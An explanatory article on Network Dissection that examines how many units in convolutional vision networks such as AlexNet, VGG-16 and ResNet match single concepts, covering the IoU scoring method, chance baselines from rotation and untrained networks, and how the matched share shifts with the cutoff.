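# How Many Units in Vision Networks Match a Single Concept? The Figures from Network Dissection and Its Successors

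## How does Network Dissection decide that a unit matches a concept?

Network Dissection labels the internal parts of an image-recognition network with ordinary words such as "lamp", "grass" or "striped". Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017). People often cite the percentage of parts that receive a label to answer the broader question of how much of a vision network consists of parts that each respond to one thing.

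The networks in these studies are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters across the image, or across the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with one number for each position. A high number means that the filter's pattern is present at that position. A *unit* is one filter with its map, also called a channel or, in some papers, a neuron. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early work, has five convolutional layers. The last, conv5, has 256 units, each of which produces a 13-by-13 map for every image.

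Training adjusts a network's filters only to make its final answer correct, so what each unit responds to is a by-product. Some units respond to things that are easy to name. On their project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show an AlexNet trained to classify photographs by scene, such as kitchen or coast. One of its conv5 units fires on lamps, another on heads and another on stairways, although the training labels name only scenes. They call such units a hint, and only a hint, that deep networks "may not be completely opaque black boxes".

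Other units can't be described by a single name. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to multiple unrelated inputs. Their example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the unit as strongly as possible, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These have nothing obvious in common, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting a subtle feature they all share. A unit that responds to only one thing is *monosemantic*, or "pure" in Olah and colleagues' wording. A unit can be monosemantic even if the things it responds to vary in appearance. For example, the same network has a unit for dog heads that fires whichever way the dog is facing.

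The more polysemantic units a network has, the harder it is to work out how it arrives at its answers. Olah and colleagues do this by reading the connections between units. A strong connection from a wheel unit to a car unit is easy to interpret. But if each unit has five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible links, which no one can examine separately. They suspect that polysemantic units arise because a network fits in more features than it has units by spreading some features over many units, which they call superposition. In InceptionV1, they found a clean car unit in one layer and, in the next, the car signal spread over units that mostly respond to dogs.

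Before Network Dissection, researchers usually found out what a unit responds to by looking at the images that excite it most and describing them. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, object that human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, which has more than a hundred layers. They replace the human describer with a fixed collection of labelled images and a score for overlap. Their ideal is a code in which every unit matches exactly one concept. They did not expect real networks to reach it, and they knew of earlier evidence that a concept often corresponds to several units in combination, but they scored single units against single concepts to find out how near a layer comes to the ideal. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, treats this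 restriction to single filters as the main difference from later methods, which also look for concepts in combinations of units.

### The labelled images

The image collection is called Broden, for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing datasets: ADE for scenes, objects and parts, Pascal-Context for more objects, Pascal-Part for more parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset. They generated the colour labels automatically, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. In their conference talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) put the total at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories:

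| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | individual pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | individual pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | individual pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The class counts add up to 1,376, not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category, such as object in one source dataset and part in another. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released gives each label a "primary" category, where it has the greatest coverage, which would be unnecessary if every label had only one.

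To merge five datasets into Broden, Bau and colleagues reduced every label to an English word, joined synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, and a unit's activation there counts towards its match with all three concepts.

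*CoSy* (2024), a later paper on testing textual descriptions of neurons, notes two limits of Network Dissection: it can only use labels from its labelled dataset, Broden, and it gives each neuron only one concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the first limit, noting that a unit will score badly if it responds to a clearly understandable concept that Broden lacks.

### From activations to a label

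Network Dissection treats each unit as if it were a program for marking out one kind of thing in a picture, and measures how well it marks out each concept in Broden. The steps for a unit *k* are as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image *x* through the network and record the unit's activation map. The network's weights stay as they are, and no further training takes place.
2. Pool the values from all positions of all the maps and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. A conv5 unit of AlexNet has 169 positions in each of 63,305 images, which makes about 10.7 million values. Some 53,500 of them lie above the threshold.
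3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. Each original value sits at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the patch of the image that can influence it.
4. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels are the activation mask, $M_k(x)$.
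5. For every concept *c*, compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry that label, and compute one overlap score for the whole dataset.
6. Keep the concept with the highest score. If that score is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept. If it is lower, the unit has no match.

Step 2 uses a separate threshold for each unit because some units produce much larger numbers than others. A common threshold would give units with large values huge masks and units with small values none. Separate thresholds give every unit a mask of roughly the same total size, but the 99.5% of a unit's values below its threshold are not used in choosing its label.

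The overlap score in step 5 is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's regions, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. A score of 1 would mean that the mask covers exactly the labelled pixels, and a score of 0 that the two don't overlap. The score falls when the unit fires where the concept is absent or fails to fire where it is present.

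Network Dissection adds up pixels over the dataset before dividing, so the score is not the average of the scores for single images. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as *c*. For object concepts, this excludes the texture photographs, which have no object labels. If they were included and a lamp unit fired on a lamp in one of them, that would count as an error.

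### A small example in pixels

Suppose that the dataset has four images of 10 by 10 pixels. Images A, B and C have object labels. Image D is a texture photograph without any. (The mask in this example is far larger than 0.5% of the pixels, to keep the numbers readable.) For the concept "lamp", the counts are:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Mask pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
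| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 6 | 30 |

The IoU is 6/30, or 0.20. In image A the unit fires on half of the lamp and also past its edge, in B it does not fire on the lamp at all, and in C it fires where there is no lamp. Averaging the scores of these three images would give 0.125. Image D is not counted, however strongly the unit fires there.

Now suppose that image C contains a window of 35 pixels, the only window in the dataset, and that the six mask pixels in C all lie on it. For "window" the intersection is 6, the union is 35 + 16 − 6 = 45, and the IoU is 0.13. Both scores are well above 0.04, so the unit responds to lamps and to windows, but step 6 records it only as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, and they use the top-ranked label in their analysis. That simplification is reasonable for comparing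 networks, which was their purpose, but it removes some of the evidence needed to count polysemantic units.

The cutoff of 0.04 is also low. If the mask and the concept's regions have equal areas, they need to share only about 8% of that area to reach it. A perfect match would score 1, but even the units that Bau and colleagues chose to display at the top of their project page score between 0.058 and 0.293. Scores are low partly because an IoU can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one, and the mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset. A concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels can therefore score at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, and a more widespread concept cannot pass. This limit matters most for colours, because every pixel has one. An average colour covers an eleventh of all pixels, so a unit that fired only on that colour would score at most about 0.055.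 The limit is looser for the other categories, because their IoU is computed over fewer images and the unit's mask may cover a larger share of them.

Bau and colleagues do not derive the 0.04 cutoff. They report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. The value has still become a convention. For example, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses the same top 0.5% and 0.04 thresholds.

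### Detectors, matched share and unique detectors

There are several ways to summarize a layer's results. The number of *detectors* is the number of units whose best concept passes the cutoff. The *matched share* is that number divided by all the units in the layer. The number of *unique detectors* is, a little misleadingly, the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. In the AlexNet from the talk by Zhou and colleagues, conv5 units 144 and 200 both match "mountain", with scores of 0.13 and 0.11, so they count as two detectors but only one unique detector.

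Three hypothetical layers show how much the measures can differ. In layer P, 70 units match "dog", 30 match "grass" and 20 match "sky". In layer Q, 40 units match 40 different concepts. Layer R is much wider, and 150 of its units match a total of 60 different concepts.

| | Units | Detectors | Matched share | Unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer P | 200 | 120 | 60% | 3 | 1.5% |
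| Layer Q | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 | 20% |
| Layer R | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 60 | 6% |

P has by far the highest matched share, but its matching units cover only three concepts. R has the most unique detectors and the lowest matched share. Q has the highest value in the last column, which Zhou and colleagues call the ratio of unique detectors. That ratio is easy to mistake for the matched share because both are percentages with the number of units in the layer as the denominator.

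Real layers show the same pattern in a milder form. Zhou, Bau and Torralba count the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two networks in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object. AlexNet has 49 detectors for 21 different objects, and ResNet has 858 for 75. ResNet therefore has more than seventeen times as many detectors, but they cover less than four times as many objects. Many of the extra units match a concept that another unit in the layer already matches, most often dogs.

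Adding up the detector counts for the six categories can give a total higher than the number of matched units in the layer, and a matched share computed from that total would be too high. This happens because the sample script in the code from Bau and colleagues takes each unit's best concept within every category and tests each one against the cutoff separately. A unit that passes for "dog" among the objects and also for some texture is counted in both categories. The same script computes the overall number of detectors correctly, from each unit's single best score.

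Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of distinct concepts that align with its units. Zhou and colleagues also plot the ratio of unique detectors, but they keep the number as their metric because they think it better measures the diversity and coverage of the concepts that emerge. The choice affects their results, since ResNet comes first by number and VGG, an older and narrower network, comes first by ratio. The number of unique detectors is useful for comparing the range of concepts found in different networks. It doesn't show how many units respond to a single concept, because seventy dog units add the same amount to it as one. The matched share does measure this. The released script stores it under the name "ratio of detectors", but it was never the headline measure of the original work.

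## What share of units did Network Dissection match, and how many would match by chance?

Network Dissection matches a concept to about 39% of the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. That figure means little unless we know what share would match in a layer whose units had not learned any concepts, and the published evidence on that share is patchier than the evidence for the 39%.

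### The counts for AlexNet

On their project page, Bau and colleagues list the best concept and score for every unit in each network they dissected. Several entries are snapshots of a single AlexNet at different stages of its training on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene. Training is counted in iterations, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of 256 photographs. In their conference talk, they give a count for another AlexNet, trained on a version of Places with 365 kinds of scene.

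| Network and layer | Categories counted | Detectors | Matched share | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places205, conv5, 2.4 million iterations | all six | 99 of 256 | 38.7% | 61 |
| Places205, conv5, 1.2 million iterations | all six | 102 of 256 | 39.8% | 64 |
| Places205, conv3, 300,818 iterations | all six | 101 of 384 | 26.3% | 38 |
| Places365, conv5 | objects only | 81 of 256 | 31.6% | 40 |

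The two conv5 snapshots of the Places205 network agree closely. Of the 102 units that pass the cutoff after 1.2 million iterations, 96 still pass after 2.4 million, and 90 of those keep the same label. Some of the label changes are trivial, such as "sofa" to "seat cushion", but unit 204 goes from "road" to "ceiling". Both snapshots come from unusually long training. Zhou and colleagues stop training their baseline model at 300,000 iterations, an eighth as many as the later snapshot.

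At 2.4 million iterations, 51 of the 99 detectors match objects and 36 match textures. The rest are five scene detectors, four part detectors, two units that match the material "food" and one that matches "red". So more than a third of the detectors in this network's best-known layer match textures like "grid", "chequered" and "swirly", which most people don't have in mind when they hear that a unit detects a concept. The most common label is "tree", with six units. "Skyscraper" counts as two of the 61 unique detectors because Broden includes it as both an object and a scene.

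Conv3 has about as many detectors as conv5 but more units (384), so its matched share is much lower. Textures account for 57 of conv3's 101 detectors. Most of its 31 object detectors match grass, trees or sky.

The 81 detectors in the talk are all object detectors, so the comparable figure for the Places205 network at 2.4 million iterations is 51, not 99. Those 51 units make up 19.9% of the layer and cover 31 objects. The Places365 network therefore has considerably more object detectors, and its matched share over all six categories is at least 31.6%. The different training set may explain part of the gap, and the counting method may explain another part. If the talk counts units by their best object label, as the released script does, its total includes units that match some texture even better. The Places205 list counts each unit only once, under its best label overall.

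Human judges find many more interpretable units than Network Dissection does. Zhou and colleagues used descriptions that three people had written for each AlexNet unit after looking at the image patches that activate it most. They asked other people whether the descriptions were valid, and these judges accepted a description for 194 of the 256 units in conv5 (76%) and 247 of the 384 in conv3 (64%). These people saw only the strongest responses, so the figures may be too high. But the gap of more than thirty percentage points in each layer is a good reason not to treat every unmatched unit as polysemantic.

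### The 2020 version and VGG-16

Three years later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published new counts for a deeper network, VGG-16, which they took from the creators of Places365. They kept the IoU cutoff of 0.04 but changed most of what goes into the score:

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation mask | top 0.5% of values | top 1% of values |
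| Source of concept labels | mostly human annotators | a segmentation network |
| Images | Broden | Places365 photographs held out from training |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Categories | scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colours | objects, parts, materials, colours |

A segmentation network labels the pixels of an image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain on the paper's web page that using these labels instead of human ones lets them dissect a network on the kind of images it was trained on, as well as networks that generate images, for which no human labels exist. But the labels contain the segmentation network's mistakes. Its average IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so a unit can score lower for correctly detecting a concept that the segmentation network mislabels.

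The larger vocabulary is also less varied than it looks. For each of the 335 object classes, Bau and colleagues added four "parts": the top, bottom, left and right halves of a box drawn around the object. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts in the list. The vocabulary also no longer includes textures, which supplied 36 of the 99 AlexNet detectors.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, conv5_3, has 512 units, which together match 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Bau and colleagues mention that several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", have more than one unit, so the share of units matched is at least 18.2% (93 of 512) and probably much higher. The corresponding figure for AlexNet is 23.8% (61 concepts for 256 units), though the two networks were measured with different vocabularies and activation thresholds. In VGG-16's conv5_1, two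 layers before conv5_3, the units match 70 concepts: 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

Bau and colleagues also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens. They compared each unit's activation with the objects in the finished picture. In the layer with the most matches, they report 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. If these are counts of units, the total is 67 of 512, or 13.1%. But they may be counts of concepts again, because Bau and colleagues also write that "oven" and "chair" each match many units in that layer. The 2020 paper was mainly meant to find out what happens when units are switched on or off, and it isn't a good source for a matched share.

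### How much overlap would random masks produce?

The simplest meaning of "by chance" is that a unit's activation mask falls on the image without any relation to what the image shows. Suppose that the mask covers a fraction *m* of all pixels and the concept a fraction *p*. If the two are independent, they share a fraction *mp*, and the expected score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{mp}{m + p - mp}$$

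The chance score is always lower than both *m* and *p*. With the original setting, *m* is 0.005, so a concept that covers 10% of all pixels has a chance score of 0.0048, and one that covers 0.5% has a score of 0.0025. To reach the cutoff of 0.04, a mask of this size must overlap the concept at least 7.7 times as much as an unrelated mask would, whatever the concept's size.

Counting only images with labels of the right category can raise the chance score, because a unit can concentrate its mask on a small group of images. For example, a unit that fires mainly on the texture photographs has a much larger *m* there. But each of the 47 textures covers only about 2% of those photographs, so the chance score is at most about 0.02.

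Random masks are too easy a baseline for judging the 39%, since practically no unit would match a concept by chance. A filter with arbitrary weights still responds to something in the image, perhaps to green areas or fine horizontal stripes. Its mask can therefore overlap a Broden concept such as grass or "banded" many times more than a random mask would, even if the network has learned nothing about that concept. A useful baseline has to keep the structure of real activations and remove only what is supposed to be special about the units. Zhou and colleagues did this by mixing the units of a trained layer.

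### Rotating the units

The values of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units at one position of an image define a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of units, which Network Dissection can score as if it were a unit.

Zhou and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that interpretability is a property of the whole representation space, so a typical direction matches a concept about as well as a unit does. They treated this as the default because earlier researchers had found that images that excite random combinations of units are as coherent as images that excite single units. The second is that interpretable directions are rare and training aligns them with individual units.

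To decide between the two, they replaced the layer's output *f(x)* with *Qf(x)*, where *Q* is a random orthogonal matrix. Multiplying by *Q* rotates the whole space and leaves all distances and angles between points as they were. The value of the new unit *i* is

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{256} Q_{ij}\, f_j(x)$$

Network Dissection drew *Q* by filling a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then using the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make its columns perpendicular and of length one. This makes every rotation equally likely. The 256 squared weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. Each new unit therefore mixes all 256 old ones, and none dominates.

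A simplified calculation shows why blending should lower the scores if the original units are special. If a lamp unit's mask and the lamp regions are equally large and share a fifth of their area, the IoU is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Blending the lamp unit equally with a unit that responds to something else gives a mask of the same size, but only half of it comes from the lamp unit, so the overlap with lamps halves and the IoU falls to 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. In a blend of four units, the IoU is 0.026, which is too low to count as a match.

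Zhou and colleagues found that the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. They also tried partial rotations, *Q^α*, with *α* between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, and *Q^α* makes each turn by the fraction *α* of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell gradually as *α* increased and the directions moved away from the original units.

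The result of one random rotation could be due to chance, so Network Dissection repeated the complete rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped substantially in both, with a larger drop in the Places365 network, which started with more of them.

The rotation does not remove any information. If *g* is the rest of the network, applying the inverse rotation first, *g(Qᵀr)*, gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated values without being given the inverse. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365, then reset and retrained its last three layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its matches with concepts and remain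 about as useful for classification.

Network Dissection also compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction in a rotated layer. The single units usually matched the concept better, both in IoU and visually. For "head", the images that most activated the rotated direction looked highly consistent, and only its IoU over the whole dataset was worse. This may help explain why earlier researchers, who judged by the top images, saw no difference between units and random combinations.

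The experiment is good evidence against the default hypothesis for AlexNet, but much weaker evidence about how many units respond to a single thing. In the lamp example, the blend of two units scores 0.053, which still passes the cutoff, although the blend has two unrelated meanings. A layer in which every unit had two or three meanings could show the same large drop when a rotation mixes hundreds of units together. A comparison with random directions also does not rule out that a carefully chosen combination of units matches a concept better than any single unit does.

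The 80% also refers to unique detectors, so it can't be converted into a matched share. If the original layer covered about 60 concepts, the rotated one would cover about twelve. Twelve units might match those concepts, or 5% of the layer, but a hundred might match them if many of the rotated units respond to the same common things. The rotated layer would then have nearly the same matched share as the original. So the best-known control experiment in this literature doesn't provide a chance level for the matched share, which is the most-cited kind of figure.

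### Why the axes might be special

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* comes closer because it reports the fraction of interpretable units under rotation, and it also offers an explanation for the AlexNet result. Most convolutional networks pass each unit's output through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU acts on every unit separately, so it treats the axes differently from all other directions. The researchers prove that reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only changes that can be made after the ReLU instead of before it with the same result. If a rotation mixes the units before the ReLU, no linear step afterwards can undo it for all inputs.

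They tested this on small five-layer networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They transformed the values just before a ReLU, froze the layers up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did. Zhou and colleagues had applied their rotation after the ReLU, where the next layer can reverse it, so their network lost almost no accuracy.

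If the ReLU is what makes the axes special, the advantage of single units should disappear without it. The researchers dissected three networks trained on ImageNet, rotating each by increasing amounts:

| Network | ReLU on the layer's output | Fraction of interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | rises |

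These layers are the outputs of residual blocks, where the network adds a block's input back to its result. ResNet-50 normally applies a ReLU to the sum. The modified version omits it, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, has none there either. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept to begin with.

For ResNet-50, this extends the AlexNet finding from the number of concepts to the share of units. In the other two networks, a random blend of units is at least as likely to match a concept as a single unit is. Their matched shares are therefore a property of the layer's space as a whole, not evidence that training has given individual units a meaning. A researcher would have to repeat the rotation on a new architecture to know which case applies. Three networks are a small sample, and ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in more than the missing ReLU,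 but the modified ResNet-50 isolates that one change fairly well.

### A network that has hardly been trained

Rotation scrambles the units of a trained network while preserving what it has learned. The opposite control is to dissect a network that has not been trained. Bau and colleagues did this with an AlexNet with random weights, and they also dissected snapshots of the Places205 network starting at iteration 1. The snapshot at iteration 1,108 is already reason to doubt a simple reading of the matched share. By then the network had processed about 284,000 photographs, less than an eighth of its training set. After 2.4 million iterations, it had gone through the set about 250 times.

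In conv4, 166 of the 384 units (43.2%) pass the cutoff at iteration 1,108, a higher share than in conv5 of the same network at the end of training.

| | conv4, iteration 1,108 | conv3, iteration 300,818 | conv5, iteration 2,400,818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 166 of 384 | 101 of 384 | 99 of 256 |
| Matched share | 43.2% | 26.3% | 38.7% |
| Unique detectors | 20 | 38 | 61 |
| Detectors per concept | 8.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
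| Object detectors | 88 | 31 | 51 |
| Texture detectors | 68 | 57 | 36 |
| Part detectors | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Most common label | grass (42 units) | grid (10 units) | tree (6 units) |

The 166 detectors cover only 20 concepts. Five labels make up about three quarters of the total: "grass" (42), "banded" (37), "sky" (20), "chequered" (14) and "sea" (13). There are no detectors for cars, beds or airplanes. The matches can be as strong as those in a trained network. The best grass unit scores 0.14, slightly more than the 0.13 of the best grass unit in the fully trained conv5.

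The likely reason is that these concepts are easy to overlap with. Grass, sky and sea fill large areas with a single colour and texture, and banded and chequered photographs repeat a simple pattern from edge to edge. A filter that responds to that colour, texture or pattern will respond across much of the area. Broden classifies grass, sky and sea as objects, so filters that match them by colour or texture are counted as object detectors.

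Zhou and colleagues measure interpretability by unique detectors, and write that object and part detectors begin to emerge in conv5 at about 10,000 iterations. Conv4 already has 88 object detectors at iteration 1,108, but they cover just seven objects.

The barely trained layer shows that a share of around 40% can arise before a network has learned to tell most objects apart. A high share alone is therefore not evidence that training has assigned concepts to units. The three columns don't show that the matched share falls during training, because they come from different layers, and conv4 may have a higher share than conv5 at every stage.

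The 39% should be compared with the share for conv5 of the same architecture with random weights, scored with the same images, concepts and cutoff. If that share were 5%, training would account for nearly all the matches in the trained layer. If it were 35%, the 39% would be almost no evidence of an effect of training, and the evidence would instead be that the trained units match 61 concepts, including cars, beds and airplanes, rather than a handful. Subtracting the baseline would not give the share of units that learned a concept, because a unit that matches "grass" with random weights may match "horse" after training. It would count as a detector both times, even though training had changed what it responds to.

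## How much does the figure depend on the IoU cutoff?

The 39% for the Places205 AlexNet depends heavily on the IoU cutoff of 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.045, the share of matched units would be 33%, and with one just below 0.10 it would be 7%. Network Dissection also uses a second threshold, which limits a unit's mask to the top 0.5% of its values and so helps determine which concepts can reach the cutoff.

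### What a score of 0.04 requires

An IoU combines two simpler quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of the mask that lies on the concept. Recall, *R*, is the share of the concept that the mask covers. If the mask has *M* pixels, the concept has *C* and they share *I*, then *P = I/M*, *R = I/C* and

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{M + C - I} = \frac{1}{\frac{M}{I} + \frac{C}{I} - 1} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1}$$

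In the earlier lamp example, 6 of the 16 mask pixels lay on lamps (*P* = 37.5%), and the mask covered 6 of the 20 lamp pixels (*R* = 30%). The formula gives an IoU of 1/(2.67 + 3.33 − 1) = 0.20, as before.

A unit has an IoU of 0.04 when 1/*P* + 1/*R* = 26, where *P* is its precision and *R* is its recall. With a precision of 50%, it needs a recall of only 4.2%, so it can pass the cutoff while missing almost 96% of the concept. With a precision of 10%, it needs a recall of 6.25%, so it can pass even though 90% of its strongest responses fall outside the concept.

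Some of this imprecision is harmless, since a mask enlarged from a 13-by-13 grid will spill over the edges of most objects. But a unit with a precision of 10% could easily have a second or third meaning too.

Typical precision and recall are not much higher than these minimums. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, computed both for the labels that Network Dissection gives to units in the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Precision averaged 14% and recall 15%, with an average IoU of 0.05. For 50 units of an AlexNet, precision averaged 15% and recall 13%, and the average IoU was 0.03, which is below the cutoff.

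### How the small mask limits the score

The overlap between mask and concept can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union can't be smaller than the larger. If the mask covers a share *m* of the scored pixels and the concept a share *c*, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, c)}{\max(m, c)}$$

With *m* at 0.5%, this ceiling excludes concepts that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels.

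Between these limits, the cutoff is much stricter for some concepts than for others. The overlap is *Pm* when measured from the mask and *Rc* when measured from the concept, so *R = Pm/c*. Putting this into the formula for the IoU gives the precision that a unit needs to reach 0.04:

$$P_{\text{needed}} = \frac{1 + c/m}{26}$$

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Precision needed | Recall at that point | Precision compared with an unrelated mask |
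|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 200 times |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% | 46 times |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 1% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 12 times |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 8 times |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 8 times |

A unit that matches a concept covering 5% of the pixels must have at least 42% of its mask on that concept. For a concept covering 0.1% of the pixels, less than 5% of the mask is enough, although the unit must then favour the concept over the rest of the image far more strongly. Two detectors with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much of their mask falls on their concept, and the published lists give only the score.

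The ceiling also matters for judging criticism of the method. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cutoff is "surprisingly low", that the original work does not explain it, and that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 30%. The first two points are fair. The third is weaker than it sounds, because a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels would score just 0.29 even if it lay entirely on a concept covering 1.7% of them. The same paper adds that only a small fraction of ResNet's units score above 0.04 for some concept. This doesn't fit the count by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, who found 858 object detectors among the 2,048 units in ResNet's last layer, or 42% before counting any other category. The claim may come from the number of *unique* detectors, which is small compared with the number of units.

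The limits change if a unit fires mainly on the images that count for a category. If half of the unit's mask falls on a tenth of the images, and only those images count, *m* is 2.5%. Concepts that cover between 0.1% and 62.5% of the pixels in those images could then reach an IoU of 0.04.

Later versions of the method changed *m* or *c* directly. The 2020 version keeps the top 1% of activations, which lowers the precision needed to reach an IoU of 0.04 from 42% to 23% for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels. *Net2Vec* (2018), which looks for the best filter for a given concept, keeps the top 0.5% but computes the IoU only on images that contain the concept, so a unit's responses in other images no longer count against it. In the lamp example, this would remove image C and raise the score from 0.20 to 0.25. A score of 0.04 is therefore a different standard in each of the three works.

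### Recounting one layer at other cutoffs

The 39% figure comes from MIT CSAIL's list *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The list also includes the units that score below 0.04, so anyone can recount the layer at another cutoff.

The list rounds scores to two decimals. Of the 24 units listed at 0.04, 14 pass and 10 fail, so their unrounded scores lie on both sides of the cutoff. Counting every unit listed at 0.05 or more therefore applies a cutoff of 0.045, and the table gives both numbers.

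| Lowest listed score counted | True cutoff | Detectors | Matched share | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 171 | 66.8% | 96 |
| 0.04 | 0.035 | 109 | 42.6% | 67 |
| original count | 0.040 | 99 | 38.7% | 61 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 85 | 33.2% | 57 |
| 0.06 | 0.055 | 60 | 23.4% | 44 |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 17 | 6.6% | 15 |

At a cutoff of exactly 0.05, the number of detectors must be between 60 and 85. It falls to between 40 and 60 at 0.06, and to between 12 and 17 at 0.10. The units that still pass at 0.10 include ones for cars, mountains, skyscrapers and wheels, but also four for textures. The highest-scoring unit, a car unit, has an IoU of 0.19. If its precision and recall were equal, each would be about 32%.

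The share changes so quickly because many units have scores close to the cutoff. There are 65 units listed at 0.02, 62 at 0.03, 24 at 0.04, 25 at 0.05, 20 at 0.06 and 13 at 0.07. The scores tail off gradually, without the gap we would expect if the layer consisted of clear detectors and clear non-detectors. A cutoff in such a gap would give a stable count, but any cutoff in this range separates units with nearly equal scores.

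Lowering the cutoff has a larger effect than raising it. At a cutoff of 0.025, two thirds of the layer's units would count as matched. This cutoff is still at least five times the IoU expected from a mask unrelated to the image, so the argument from random masks does not rule it out.

### Does the ranking of networks stay the same?

Three more lists from the same MIT CSAIL site allow a small test of Bau and colleagues' claim that the ranking of networks doesn't depend on the cutoff. *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* comes from an early snapshot of the Places205 network. *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is for an AlexNet trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, and *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is for an AlexNet trained to work out how a camera had moved. Each layer has 256 units, so ranking the networks by detector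 count gives the same order as ranking them by the share of units matched.

Detectors, followed by unique detectors, at each true cutoff:

| Network | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places205, late | 171 / 96 | 99 / 61 | 85 / 57 | 60 / 44 | 17 / 15 |
| Places205, early | 173 / 59 | 88 / 29 | 68 / 27 | 50 / 23 | 9 / 8 |
| Camera movement | 110 / 26 | 60 / 16 | 48 / 14 | 28 / 10 | 5 / 2 |
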